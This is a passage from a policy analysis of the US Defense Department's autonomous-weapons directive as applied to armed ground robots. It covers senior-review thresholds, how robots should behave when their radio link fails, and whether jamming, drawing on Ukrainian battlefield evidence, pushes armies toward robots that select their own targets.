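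A more likely robot would combine (b) and (d), leaving tanks to the soldier and shooting down drones by itself. It cannot use the first exemption because it has an autonomous mode, but that mode fits the third. The Phalanx also has an automatic mode, and Horowitz says it needs no review because it is purely defensive. That suggests the combined robot is exempt too, but the RCV would also attack, and the directive does not explain how to treat a weapon whose modes fit different exemptions. An Army program manager would do well to take this case to the working group.

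The meaning of "mode" is also unclear. The first exemption depends both on how the Army intends the weapon to function and on what its software can do. If the Army bought a robot that could pick its own targets and locked that function, the robot would probably need no review under the flow chart. Only the lock and commanders' duty not to use the robot outside its exemption would then keep soldiers in charge of target selection.

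One way a software update can trigger senior review is by turning a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. For example, soldiers might choose every target for a Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) during its first five years in service, after which the Army might want new software that lets the vehicle choose targets itself. Even with the same hardware, the new version would need approval before formal development and again before fielding. An update that only made the software better at cueing targets would need testing but no senior review.

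Human Rights Watch says the rules on modified weapons could be an answer to criticism that early armed drones did not get proper review because they entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft. The same could happen on the ground if the Army later armed the self-driving vehicles it is now buying.

Second, an autonomous weapon that the officials have already approved needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the approval. Scharre calls this requirement a "particularly consequential addition". A robot can need a new review even if nobody has modified it. If the officials approved an RCV to hunt tanks in an empty desert and the Army then wanted to use it among farms, its software would be identical, but it would encounter tractors, trucks and people that were rare in the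 desert.

The directive does not define "substantially", which could cause trouble for software that changes often. If the Army retrained its recognition network every month, each version might differ only slightly from the last, but the twelfth might differ a great deal from the one the officials had approved. The directive sensibly uses the approved weapon, not last month's version, as the basis for comparison. But the program's staff would have to keep making that comparison, and they would have an obvious interest in finding each difference small.

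### When a prototype reaches the threshold

Experiments fall outside senior review because of how the directive defines its two thresholds, formal development and fielding. For the largest acquisition programs, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision that moves a program from proving its technology to engineering a product. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review at the end of the technology phase. Fielding covers operational use but not exercises or experiments.

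So the Army could build the robot in configuration (e), load it with live ammunition and let it find and fire on target tanks on a range without the three officials' approval. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, and later wrote that nothing in it regulates research, prototyping or experimentation. His statements are right about senior review but too broad for the directive as a whole, which applies to the "design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding, and employment" of these weapons.

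Starting the review late has advantages. Many experimental weapons never become products, so reviewing them all would waste senior officials' time, and Horowitz thinks confusion about the rules already holds back useful work. The disadvantage is that officials first see an autonomous robot when it already has a basic design, working prototypes and people who want it to succeed. They can still refuse to approve it, and most of the money is usually still unspent, but by then it is harder to ask whether the robot should select targets at all.

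It is unclear whether the RCV ever reached formal development. The Army ran it as a rapid prototyping effort, which does not have to pass through Milestone B, so the answer depends on whether one of the program's design reviews was equivalent to the one in the directive's definition. The Army had reportedly picked a winner among complete prototypes when it halted development in May 2025, so the design was probably well past the preliminary stage. But Horowitz places the first senior review after prototyping, and the RCV was still a prototype. The RCV never reached fielding, because no operational unit received one.

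For the RCV, this uncertainty probably made no practical difference. Officials said that soldiers would decide when it fired, and if soldiers also selected its targets, it was exempt at every stage. At most, the program would have had to document the exemption. The uncertainty would have mattered for an autonomous version, because the Army could have done a lot of work on it before anyone agreed that the first review was due. The second threshold is firmer, since even a prototype of an autonomous RCV could not have gone into combat without approval or a waiver.

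### Reviews that the Pentagon has disclosed

The Pentagon has never publicly named a weapon that went through senior review. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Horowitz confirmed at a 2022 symposium that no part of the department had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

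Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations for the 2019 statement: no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or some had and received waivers. A third is that some programs may never have proposed autonomous weapons because, by Horowitz's later account, many people inside the Pentagon believed the policy prohibited them. The first explanation is probably the main one, because the exemptions covered the autonomous defenses already in service, and even the most advanced new projects were still experiments in early 2023.

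Since the 2023 edition took effect, officials have said much less. A Pentagon official told civil society groups on January 30, 2023 that he could not comment on individual weapons. That August, a senior official told DefenseScoop that "we have started that process", but indicated that the details were classified. In December 2024, DefenseScoop (2024) reported that officials were still saying little about which weapons had gone through review, or with what result. Congress has since ordered annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, the first due by the end of 2025. The reports may have a classified annex, according to the summary of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

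Just Security wrote in July 2026 that there had been no reports of the US military deploying an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but that the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so. There is also no public sign that any ground robot has gone through senior review. This is only weak evidence that none has, because the Pentagon probably would not have announced a review.

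## What must an armed robot do when its radio link fails?

A soldier in full control of a robot can lose contact with it partway through an engagement. Neither edition of the directive says what the robot must do next. The 2012 edition only prohibited it from selecting new targets, and the 2023 edition dropped that prohibition. The change matters less for robots deliberately built to select targets after losing their link, because they will still normally need senior approval. But it weakens the protection against a robot doing so by mistake.

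### The sentence that the 2023 edition dropped

Paragraph 4.c.(1) of the Department of Defense's November 2012 directive required developers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapons would not select and engage any target that an authorized human operator had not already selected. The department kept the sentence in a 2017 revision that only updated titles and references.

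The sentence did not require the robot to stop, turn back or cease fire when the link failed. If a soldier had already selected a tank, the robot could go on to destroy it. A weapon had to comply with the sentence to avoid senior review, but one that did not comply could still go ahead if the senior officials approved.

The corresponding paragraph in the 2023 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, 1.2.d.(1), instead exempts the weapon from senior approval only if it has no autonomous mode. If the Army programs a Robotic Combat Vehicle to start looking for tanks by itself after 30 seconds without a signal, the vehicle has an autonomous mode, even if the crews hope never to lose the link. It therefore needs senior approval, as it would have under the 2012 edition.

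The 2012 and 2023 editions differ when a robot switches targets without anyone intending it to. Suppose a soldier selects a tank, the link drops, the tank drives behind a barn, and the tracking software locks on to a tractor that comes out the other side. Read strictly, the 2012 condition ruled out any design that allowed this, so the Army had to fix the robot or take it to the senior officials. Under the 2023 edition, the robot still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody meant it to attack the tractor, so the Army need not take it to those officials.

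The directive's general rules on failures now cover the tractor. A tester could check compliance with the old sentence by cutting the link and watching whether the gun moved to a new target. The general rules are harder to test against because they allow an acceptable level of mistakes without defining that level.

### The protections that remain

The most useful remaining rule requires a robot that can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area to end it or get new input from the operator. It can't get input over a dead link, so it must end the engagement. The 2023 wording is slightly stricter than the 2012 wording, which let a robot "seek" new input before continuing. The robot must now "obtain" that input, so sending a request over a jammed channel isn't enough.

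However, if the soldier intended to destroy a particular tank within the next minute, the robot can carry on alone for that minute.

The directive's testing rules also cover link failures. Engineers describe a robot's behavior as a set of operating states and the possible moves between them. An RCV might have one state for a good link and others for a poor link, no link, and a link that has just come back. The directive calls the description of these moves a *state transition matrix*. If the Army reprogrammed a robot to keep driving after losing its link instead of stopping, it would change the matrix. The 2012 edition required tests of every new or revised state. The 2023 edition leaves it to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, to direct these tests, but still requires a check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features.

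For robots that use AI, the directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles. One of them requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behavior. A soldier can't do that by radio once the link has failed, so the principle seems to call for a weapon that can switch itself off. Robots that don't go through senior review still undergo ordinary weapon safety reviews. Hall, writing in a military journal, describes joint reviews that cover any weapon, whether crewed, semi-autonomous or autonomous.

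The US Department of Defense's safety guide is of limited help here because its terms differ from the directive's. The guide lets one "control entity", which may be software, transfer authority over a robot to another. Under the guide, a soldier's authority could pass to software on the robot when the link drops, and the robot would still have a control entity. But it would have no operator, because the directive requires an operator to be a person. Developers who followed only the guide's definitions could therefore build an autonomous weapon without realizing it.

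### Why the drafters removed it

The best-known commentaries on the 2023 edition do not explain the deletion. Scharre went through the new text paragraph by paragraph and commented on the changes he considered most significant. He noted the new wording about modes but did not mention the sentence deleted from the same paragraph. Horowitz told reporters at the release that the new edition was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023), and does not discuss the sentence in his 2025 article. Human Rights Watch compared the two editions closely and asked a Pentagon official why several references to "control" had been removed, but its comparison does not cover this deletion.

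The drafters may have thought the sentence redundant. If every weapon with an autonomous mode needs review, a separate rule for lost links adds little, at least for intended behavior. Scharre doesn't mention the deletion, which is consistent with this explanation, because he would probably have flagged it if he thought it changed the policy.

Another possibility is that they wanted more room for weapons that keep working under jamming. Horowitz's list of reasons for the update gives this some support. He writes that the war in Ukraine had shown that AI-enabled weapons were necessary because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted systems. He also describes a future missile that finds its target without communications, after a commander has authorized force and an operator has launched it. In his view, the human judgment comes before launch, so losing contact afterwards does not remove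 it.

It seems more likely that the drafters removed the old sentence because they thought it was redundant, since the new wording replaced it and leads to the same result in the obvious cases. If so, they overlooked the tractor or thought the rules on failures were enough. The Pentagon could restore the old sentence without giving up much, because the senior officials could still approve exceptions.

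### How far the link reaches

The RCV's radio range was shorter than the Army wanted. According to Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions* (2024), soldiers had to stay within 1,000 to 2,000 meters of the robots in open country to keep the connection, and the distance could shrink to 500 meters among trees or buildings. In a 2024 demonstration at Fort Irwin, California, a driver and two teams of two rode in one vehicle behind the two robots they controlled. Norman, the Army general then in charge of the project, worried that such control vehicles were within range of enemy cannon and anti-tank missiles.

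The link can fail because the soldiers fall too far behind, a hill or a wood gets in the way, or an enemy jams the signal. A weak signal may also be enough for short commands but not for video. Breaking Defense does not report the range under jamming, or how often the link dropped and for how long. These would be the most useful numbers for judging how robots should behave, and the Army presumably has at least some of them. Its engineers were already testing ways to improve the vehicles' radios in New Jersey in May 2021, using protected communications for remote driving, according to the U.S. Army's *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications* (2021).

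Several technologies could make the radio link more reliable. Radios can combine multiple antennas with signal processing that helps a signal get around buildings and through foliage. In a mesh network, each radio passes on its neighbors' messages, so the soldier's vehicle doesn't need a clear line to the robot. Satellites would solve the range problem, but Major General Glenn Dean, who ran the Army's ground combat programs, feared delays of more than about 250 milliseconds. With that much delay, a soldier riding in a control vehicle at 20 miles an hour might overcorrect the robot's steering. Dean said the delay would not matter in most tactical situations but would matter when a robot had to fire during a fast attack.

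Some radio silence would be deliberate. Norman said that robots and control vehicles might exchange a lot of data at some moments and send only periodic messages at others, partly because the Army can't reserve a whole section of its network for robots. A robot therefore has to distinguish planned silence from a failed link. If its weapon needs a continuous signal to stay enabled, as in Kongsberg's emergency stop, planned silence would also disable it. That is safe, but the soldier would have to re-establish the full link before firing.

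The published accounts of the RCV do not explain what the vehicle itself did when its radio link broke. The safeguards on SWORDS and in Kongsberg's patent application do not prove how an RCV behaved.

### What the robot could do

In slides on the safety of unmanned systems, Fornoff lists losing communications with a robot and losing control of its weapons as separate hazards. The distinction is useful because designers must decide separately how the vehicle should move and what the gun should do.

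The simplest choice for the vehicle is to stop. A stopped robot can't run anyone over, but it may block a road or sit in the open where the enemy can destroy or capture it. If a hill is blocking the signal, the robot will also stay out of contact until the soldiers move.

The robot could instead go back to the last place where it had a signal. AFCEA, an association for military communications, describes an Army application that maps radio coverage from terrain, elevation and distance, and plots routes that lead soldiers back into range. Researchers were adapting it to help crews keep contact with uncrewed vehicles. *When Good Comms Go Bad*, a paper on groups of mobile robots, distinguishes between adjusting a robot's behavior to avoid losing contact and reacting once contact has failed. Coverage maps are useful for both, but they help more when hills block the signal than when it is jammed,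 because a jammer can make the last good position useless. Going back is also risky because the robot is carrying a loaded gun toward friendly troops who can't control it. Fornoff's list includes unsafe returns to base.

Continuing along the route makes sense when the dropout is likely to be short, for instance in a dip in the road. But the further the robot drives, the less its surroundings resemble what the soldier last saw.

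Holding fire is the safest choice for bystanders, and both editions allow it, but it lets an enemy stop the robot from firing by jamming its radio link.

If the link fails after a soldier has authorized an engagement, letting the weapon finish is more defensible for a missile than for a gun. A fire-and-forget missile such as the Javelin doesn't need the robot's link after launch. Some drones that dive into their targets can also continue without a link. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing contact, although operators usually flew them by hand until the final dive. A machine gun can stop after any round, so there is much less reason to let it keep firing when nobody can order it to stop.

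Self-defense is the hardest case. The 2023 exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles covers only operator-supervised weapons, whose operators must by definition be able to end an engagement in time even when the weapon fails, for instance because of jamming. A robot that shoots at drones while out of contact doesn't seem to meet that definition, unless someone nearby can stop it another way. If it doesn't meet the definition, it needs senior approval.

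Breaking Defense read the 2023 edition differently. It concluded that a networked defense could keep firing when the network was down, even with no supervisor on site and a remote operator who could neither see what was happening nor give orders. One argument for that reading is that the definition concerns what the designers provided, and a stop button is still part of the design when an enemy has jammed it. But the words about failure would then have very little effect, because the operator most needs the button during a failure. The stricter reading is more convincing, though the directive should settle the point explicitly.

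A robot could also defend itself by jamming an incoming drone. Both editions exempt non-lethal electronic attacks on equipment from senior review, and neither requires an operator to supervise them. Designers would have to make sure the jammer didn't block the robot's own attempts to reconnect.

The table shows how the two editions treat these choices. "Ordinary procedures" means the Army can approve the design after the usual tests and legal review, without senior review.

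| What the robot does without a link | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Stops, turns back or continues its route, and holds fire | Ordinary procedures | Ordinary procedures |
| Finishes an engagement with a target a soldier selected | Ordinary procedures, within the intended time | Ordinary procedures, within the intended time and area |
| Jams an incoming drone | Ordinary procedures | Ordinary procedures |
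| Shoots down drones that attack it | Senior approval | Probably senior approval, because nobody can supervise |
| Looks for new targets to attack | Senior approval | Senior approval |

If its radio link fails, a robot with a machine gun should probably default to ceasing fire at once, waiting a few seconds in case the link returns, and then retracing its route if the commander has judged that safe. The commander should choose the robot's movement before the mission, because the right choice depends on the terrain and on where friendly troops are.

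### A five-second dropout

Even a short interruption can make an approval out of date. For example, an RCV might be driving at 20 kilometers an hour when its camera picks up a truck with a machine gun in the back, 500 meters away and crossing the view at 40 kilometers an hour. The soldier sees that the truck is hostile and the field around it is empty, and authorizes fire, but then the link drops for five seconds.

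In that time the robot moves about 28 meters and the truck about 56. The thermal sight's view is 87 meters wide at this distance, so it extends about 44 meters to either side of the center. If the gun had stayed still, the truck would have left the view.

The robot's cameras still work, so its software can keep the gun on the truck. But the soldier's knowledge of the surroundings is now out of date. The truck may have reached a farmyard or be passing a bus. Kongsberg's patented software would check that it had kept its lock on the truck and that the approval was recent enough, but those checks would not detect the bus. The robot would need other software for that, and would then have to judge whether the soldier would still want to fire.

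If a soldier's approval reaches the robot just before the link fails, the soldier can't withdraw it. A gun that fires ten rounds a second could then fire 50 during a five-second dropout. Designers can limit this by making the weapon stop after a set time without a signal. With a limit of half a second, the gun fires about five more rounds, and with two seconds it fires 20. But a very short limit would keep interrupting the gun when the signal flickers among trees.

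If the link drops while a soldier's approval is in transit, the radio might store the approval and deliver it five seconds late. It would then look like a new order to fire, even though the scene may have changed since the soldier saw it. To prevent this, each approval could include the time of the image the soldier relied on, and the robot could reject the approval if that image was too old.

How old is too old depends on the target. Suppose the soldier has checked a circle of 20 meters around it. The approval remains sound for roughly

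*t = d / v*

where *d* is the radius of the circle and *v* is the speed at which the situation can change. The truck, moving at 11 meters a second, leaves the circle in 1.8 seconds. If the truck is parked, the main risk is that someone walks up to it. At 1.5 meters a second, a person at the edge of the circle needs about 13 seconds to get there. A single limit of five seconds would thus be too long for the moving truck and needlessly short for the parked one. These numbers only illustrate the principle, but a robot could measure the target's speed and calculate a limit for each approval. The directive would allow this method, since it sets no time limit of its own.

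A partial failure may be more dangerous than a complete one. When a link weakens, video is likely to fail before short commands do, so the soldier may still be able to fire while looking at a frozen picture. The screen might show a truck in an empty field after the truck has pulled up next to a bus. An interlock could block the trigger whenever the picture is more than, say, half a second old, and the screen could display the picture's age so that the soldier knows why the gun won't fire.

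Responsibility also becomes harder to assign as more time passes between approval and firing. Just Security describes a drone swarm whose targets scatter after a commander has approved the attack, and says it is unclear whether the commander would be held responsible for an unlawful strike. A robot that loses its link for five seconds poses the same problem on a smaller scale. If the Army recorded when the soldier saw the picture, when the approval arrived and when the gun fired, investigators could at least tell whether the soldier had approved the scene the robot fired into.

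The simplest rule is that earlier approvals have lapsed when the link comes back, and the soldier must look again before authorizing fire. After a five-second dropout, the platoon waits a few more seconds. But under this rule, an enemy who can jam the link for an hour can prevent the robot from firing for that long.

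## Will jamming push armed ground robots toward selecting their own targets?

Jamming will probably lead armies to build ground robots that drive and shoot down drones on their own well before it leads them to build robots that choose which people or vehicles to attack. If an enemy can keep a robot from firing for an hour by jamming it, an army has a reason to let the robot fight without an operator. But in Ukraine, where Russian jamming is intense and thousands of ground robots are in use, officers report that people still decide when the robots fire.

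### From jamming to autonomous fire

People who expect jamming to produce autonomous weapons reason roughly like this:

1. A remotely controlled robot needs a working link to its operator.
2. A capable enemy can cut that link.
3. An armed robot that can't fire without the link is then useless.
4. Armies will therefore let robots select targets themselves.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which followed the president's June 2026 order to update the directive, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call the link a "tether" and consider it the critical weakness of today's drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats. Once jamming, terrain or distance cuts it, they write, most of these machines become "scrap that falls out of the sky or drifts off course". They want machines that take a goal from a person and work out the route, the target and the method of attack themselves. Horowitz makes a similar argument.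 Jensen, whom Warrior Maven cites, thinks states would probably remove people from the loop if their survival depended on it.

An aircraft that loses its link can fall out of the sky and a boat can drift off course, but a ground robot can stay where it is. Whether jamming pushes ground robots toward selecting their own targets therefore depends largely on whether a robot waiting for a signal is useless.

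### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the best evidence because it uses so many ground robots. Its industry delivered 15,000 of them to frontline units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to the Modern War Institute. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) reported that Delta, the Ukrainian military's battlefield management software, recorded 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August.

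Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, puts combat at only 2 percent of ground-robot tasks in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a whole battalion of the machines. If that share held for the entire country, which nobody has shown, it would mean about 500 combat missions in August. Tencore, which makes and sells ground robots, forecast demand for around 40,000 of them in 2026, with 10 to 15 percent armed, according to Audacy's *Ukraine deploys armed ground robots against Russian forces*.

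NC13, a unit that carries out only strike missions, has the heaviest documented combat use of ground robots. Tucha (2026), in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, reports more than 60 assaults and special operations in nine months, plus 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines. These are the unit's own figures, and they include both robots with guns and robots that carry explosives to a dugout and detonate.

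In 2025 the same soldiers used a single robot with a 12.7 mm machine gun to defend an intersection for 45 days. The robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. Drones watched from overhead and passed targeting data to the robot's remote operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). If an enemy had jammed both the drones and the robot, target selection software on the robot would have replaced the operator, but without the drones' overhead view it would have had to find targets using only the robot's own cameras, about a meter above the ground.

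Robots have also attacked without infantry beside them. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a robot on the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of coast, where it engaged targets with a machine gun and an "AI-assisted targeting system", Bidochko writes. It is unclear from this phrase who chose the targets. In November Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Drones also destroy most of the ground robots that Ukraine loses, the Modern War Institute reports. So drones seem to be a bigger danger to armed robots in this war than losing the radio link.

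A deputy battalion commander with the callsign Afghan said in a report carried by MyJoyOnline that the robots can move and detect the enemy by themselves, but that their operator decides whether to open fire. He said that many of the limits on autonomy are self-imposed, for reasons of ethics and humanitarian law. An officer has obvious reasons to say this to a reporter, but it fits what manufacturers advertise. DevDroid, for example, has added AI detection to its ground robots to help operators notice people and movement at longer range, according to the Lowy Institute. The head of Ark Robotics, another manufacturer, estimates that at most 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous, Bidochko reports. That estimate is rough and covers more than ground robots.

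### How reliably can an enemy cut the link?

Ukrainian crews use radio, Starlink satellites, fiber-optic cable and airborne relays, and switch among them as conditions change. Each fails in its own way.

Russian jamming disrupts the robots' radio links, and so does Ukrainian jamming aimed at something else. Jammers can't affect a fiber-optic cable, but cables have other problems. When Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology incubator, tested them on seven models of ground robot in spring 2025, the cables snagged on debris and vegetation, according to Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025). A blast can also cut the cable, and its length limits how far the robot can go, as RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out.

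Starlink reaches further and resists jamming by switching rapidly between frequencies, according to BBC Science Focus' *These terrifying robots could be the future of war*. But since mid-2026 Russia has fielded jammers that flood Starlink's frequencies. Bidochko writes that even without jamming, Starlink often can't carry the continuous video that an armed ground robot sends back. The Modern War Institute attributes poor pictures to the terminals' low bandwidth, which may be as little as 10 megabits per second.

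Terrain can break a robot's control link with no enemy present. Jorge Rivero, who wrote the Modern War Institute's analysis, operated a bomb disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013. His team's missions failed most often because they lost line of sight around buildings and ditches. At an exercise in Latvia in May 2026, dense woodland repeatedly interfered with control of ground robots, according to Developments Today's *Autonomy still depends on connectivity*.

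Having several links helps, but they can fail together. Woods that block the radio may also block the satellite link, and a competent enemy will jam both at once. If a robot has three links that each fail 20 percent of the time, all three will therefore be down together more often than the 0.8 percent expected if the failures were independent. Bidochko reports that the Kyiv School of Economics Institute lists automatic switching between channels among the most urgent improvements.

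Distance also matters. For simple radios in open space, the strength of the jamming at the robot, relative to the operator's signal, is roughly

*R = (J / S) × (s / j)²*

where *J* and *S* are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and *j* and *s* are their distances from the robot. Suppose the jammer is ten times as powerful as the transmitter and 10 kilometers from the robot. If the operator is also 10 kilometers away, the jamming is ten times as strong as the signal. If the operator moves up to 2 kilometers, it is only 0.4 times as strong, and the robot may well hear the command. Hills, trees and better antennas change these numbers a great deal.

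The crews of the Army's robotic combat vehicles would have been close enough to have some natural protection against jamming. Ukrainian practice is moving toward longer distances. Many early robots had a control range of two to five kilometers, while supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometers through the area that enemy drones can reach. DevDroid's head of research told The Independent's *Ukraine’s land robots are revolutionising the shapeshifting war with Russia* that an operator can sit 50 kilometers from the robot. This is a manufacturer's claim, but it shows what customers want. An army needs satellites, relays or cable to keep operators far from danger and still have a link that is hard to jam, because direct radio links are easier to jam at long range.

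A capable enemy can therefore cut the link at particular times and places, but not in general. Ukraine could hardly have tripled its robot missions in eight months if Russia could stop them at will. Supply missions are an easier test, however, because a robot carrying water can survive a break in the video that would ruin an attack.

### What a robot loses by waiting

Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a ground robot spent 12 hours fetching a wounded soldier, driving about 12 kilometers each way. Bidochko writes that a drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived. A flying drone could not have paused like that, because staying in the air drains its battery.

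Waiting is still dangerous. A broken video link can leave a robot in a crater or on an open road, and RAND describes a battlefield where the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometers of the front. But the risk is acceptable for a cheap robot, because nobody on its own side dies if it holds fire and the enemy destroys it. DevDroid charges the Ukrainian military about $30,000 for a ground robot, or $50,000 with a heavy machine gun, according to The Independent. The US Army's ceiling is $650,000, 13 times the price of DevDroid's armed robot. At that price, commanders will be less willing to let a robot hold fire until the enemy shoots first, so buying expensive robots may add to the pressure for autonomous fire.

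The argument for autonomy is strongest when the robot is defending something. An enemy would have good reason to start jamming a few minutes before an assault, and a robot guarding a platoon's flank would then be unable to fire when the platoon needs it. Commanders could have a soldier control the robot by cable from a few hundred meters behind it, or cover the same ground with a second weapon. Both options use soldiers for work that armies buy robots to spare them.

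Letting the robot drive itself solves much of the jamming problem without letting it select targets. A remote driver needs continuous video, possibly for hours, but a soldier who authorizes a shot may need only a few pictures and a moment to reply. A 100-kilobyte picture takes eight seconds to send over a poor link of 100 kilobits per second. By the earlier estimate of how quickly an approval goes out of date, that is too slow for a truck crossing a field but acceptable for a parked one. A self-driving robot can also back out of the jamming, reconnect and show the soldier what it found. Ukraine's priorities follow this reasoning. Bidochko lists navigating without GPS, recognizing hazards and threats, and continuing or returning after losing communications.

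RAND considers driving across a battlefield without human help at least as complex as driving a robotaxi through London. The computers this requires either go on the robot, which makes it more expensive, or sit elsewhere and depend on the same vulnerable link. But while a driving mistake usually means losing a robot, a mistake in choosing targets can kill people who should never have been attacked.

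### Drones that continue without a signal

Aerial drones have gone furthest toward working without a link to an operator. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could correct their flight paths after losing the signal, use computer vision to identify and prioritize targets, and detonate by themselves. If an operator had chosen the particular aircraft on one airfield, the directive would probably treat such a drone as semi-autonomous, although a drone that sets its own priorities comes close to being autonomous.

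Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous weapon.

CSIS seems to contradict itself about this drone. Bondar and Mande write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on the machine itself, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements can be true if they use different standards. By end-to-end autonomy, they mean that a machine given a goal can plan its route, navigate without GPS, find the target and choose how to strike. The directive's definition requires only that a weapon select and engage targets without further intervention, so a drone that flies a set route and attacks whatever its software recognizes would meet it. Bondar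 and Mande don't explain the difference. They use the second statement to support a call for faster American experiments, and it makes Russia sound further ahead than the first does. The only Russian system they name as fully autonomous is an aerial drone.

Russia's ground robots do not look like a source of pressure yet. Bidochko counts at least 32 documented models, at least 20 of them with confirmed combat use, but far fewer missions than Ukraine's.

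Weapons that select their own targets were not first developed because of jamming. Just Security notes that the Israeli Harpy has been able to find and destroy radars by itself since the early 1990s. A radar is easy for a machine to find because it transmits a signal, unlike a rifleman lying in a hedge.

### Recognizing people who must not be attacked

An armed ground robot mostly faces people, and the law of war protects many of them. Civilians may be sheltering in the cellars of a contested town. Soldiers who surrender, or who are too badly wounded to fight, are no longer lawful targets. Even when software correctly identifies a person with a rifle, that does not establish whether the person is a lawful target. Afghan told reporters that the reason for keeping an operator is that robots can "misidentify the wrong person or attack a civilian", according to Audacy.

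Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade captured a Russian position in July 2025 using only uncrewed machines. One ground robot had already wrecked a dugout and another was approaching when the survivors gave up, according to the brigade's statement in Defense One (2026). Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* reports that they wrote their surrender on cardboard, which Ukrainian soldiers read through a drone's camera. Aerial drones then led two of the survivors to Ukrainian lines.

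A robot working alone would have had to detect the cardboard, interpret it, and stop. Engineers could train software to recognize raised hands or a white flag, and perhaps to read handwriting. But frightened people improvise signals that the software may not have been trained on. It would also have to respond sensibly, such as by keeping the robot's gun on the men without firing while they walked away. Such cases are not rare. The Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that more than 100 Russian soldiers laid down their arms to uncrewed systems over a single winter, according to the Lowy Institute.

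Wounded soldiers may be even harder to recognize, since they often give no signal. A man lying motionless behind a wall may be dead, unconscious, hiding or taking aim. A soldier who has watched him for a minute may have seen him fall. Software could in principle use earlier footage in the same way, but only if the robot's cameras had been on him the whole time.

A remote gunner with a blurred picture also makes mistakes, and may be frightened or angry. A robot has no life to lose, so it could at least follow a rule never to fire at anyone who isn't shooting. That is a reasonable argument for a cautious robot, but it does little to justify letting a jammed robot attack, because commanders want autonomy under jamming so that the robot can fire promptly.

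### Options between silence and free choice

An army has options between a robot that stops attacking when it loses its link and one that attacks whatever it finds. The most modest is to let the robot finish with a target that a soldier selected before the link failed, but this suits a ground robot only if the target is already in its sights. At 15 kilometers per hour, a robot needs 20 minutes to reach a target 5 kilometers away, while a drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour needs three. The dugout shows what can change in that time without tracking software detecting it, because the dugout had not moved and the only new information was on the cardboard.

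A commander could instead allow a robot to attack a class of targets inside a marked area for a limited time. The limits reduce the number of possible mistakes, but they work only if the commander knows who is inside and who can get there. Someone walking at 1.5 meters per second covers a kilometer in about 11 minutes, so an area 2 kilometers across with no civilians at noon may have one at its center by 12:11. Friendly soldiers can be there too. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The enemy destroyed six robots sent to fetch him before another brought him out. Bounded areas make more sense at sea or in open desert, or for a few minutes across a minefield that nobody can cross on foot.

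Restricting the robot to firing at equipment would not protect tank crews, and in this war even uncrewed vehicles may have people on them. The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and dead. The Modern War Institute describes one robot that carried a wounded man in an armored capsule. Software that looks for enemy ground robots could easily mistake the capsule for a load of ammunition. The restriction would also rule out much of what armed robots are for. Holding an intersection mostly means shooting at infantry, although a robot did engage a Russian armored carrier at close range in November 2025.

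Defense against drones is the most convincing use of autonomous fire on a ground robot, since drones are the main threat and nobody is aboard them. Ukraine is already testing AI-enabled air-defense gun turrets such as the Sky Sentinel in combat. But friendly drones often fly above a ground robot, as they did for 45 days at the intersection, and a gun that shot at every drone would bring down the one its operator was using to see or the one guiding prisoners. Bullets that miss a low-flying drone could also hit someone or something on the ground. Designers can reduce both risks with identification signals and limits on how low the gun may point, although jamming might block the signals. As discussed earlier, a gun that fired on drones autonomously while out of contact would probably need senior approval.

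### What the US Army has said

Army leaders have often discussed autonomy since 2025, but mostly for driving, supply and drone defense. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll was talking about reacting to drone swarms when he told Congress in May 2026 that "a human being cannot do that alone" (New Kerala, *Drones and AI Will Define Future Warfare, US Army Warns Lawmakers*, 2026). Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who leads the Army's space and missile defense command, said in August 2025 that warfare was moving toward "autonomous, remotely operated and artificial intelligence-enabled systems" (The Washington Times, 2025). His list includes remotely operated systems, so it hardly commits the Army to robots that choose their own targets.

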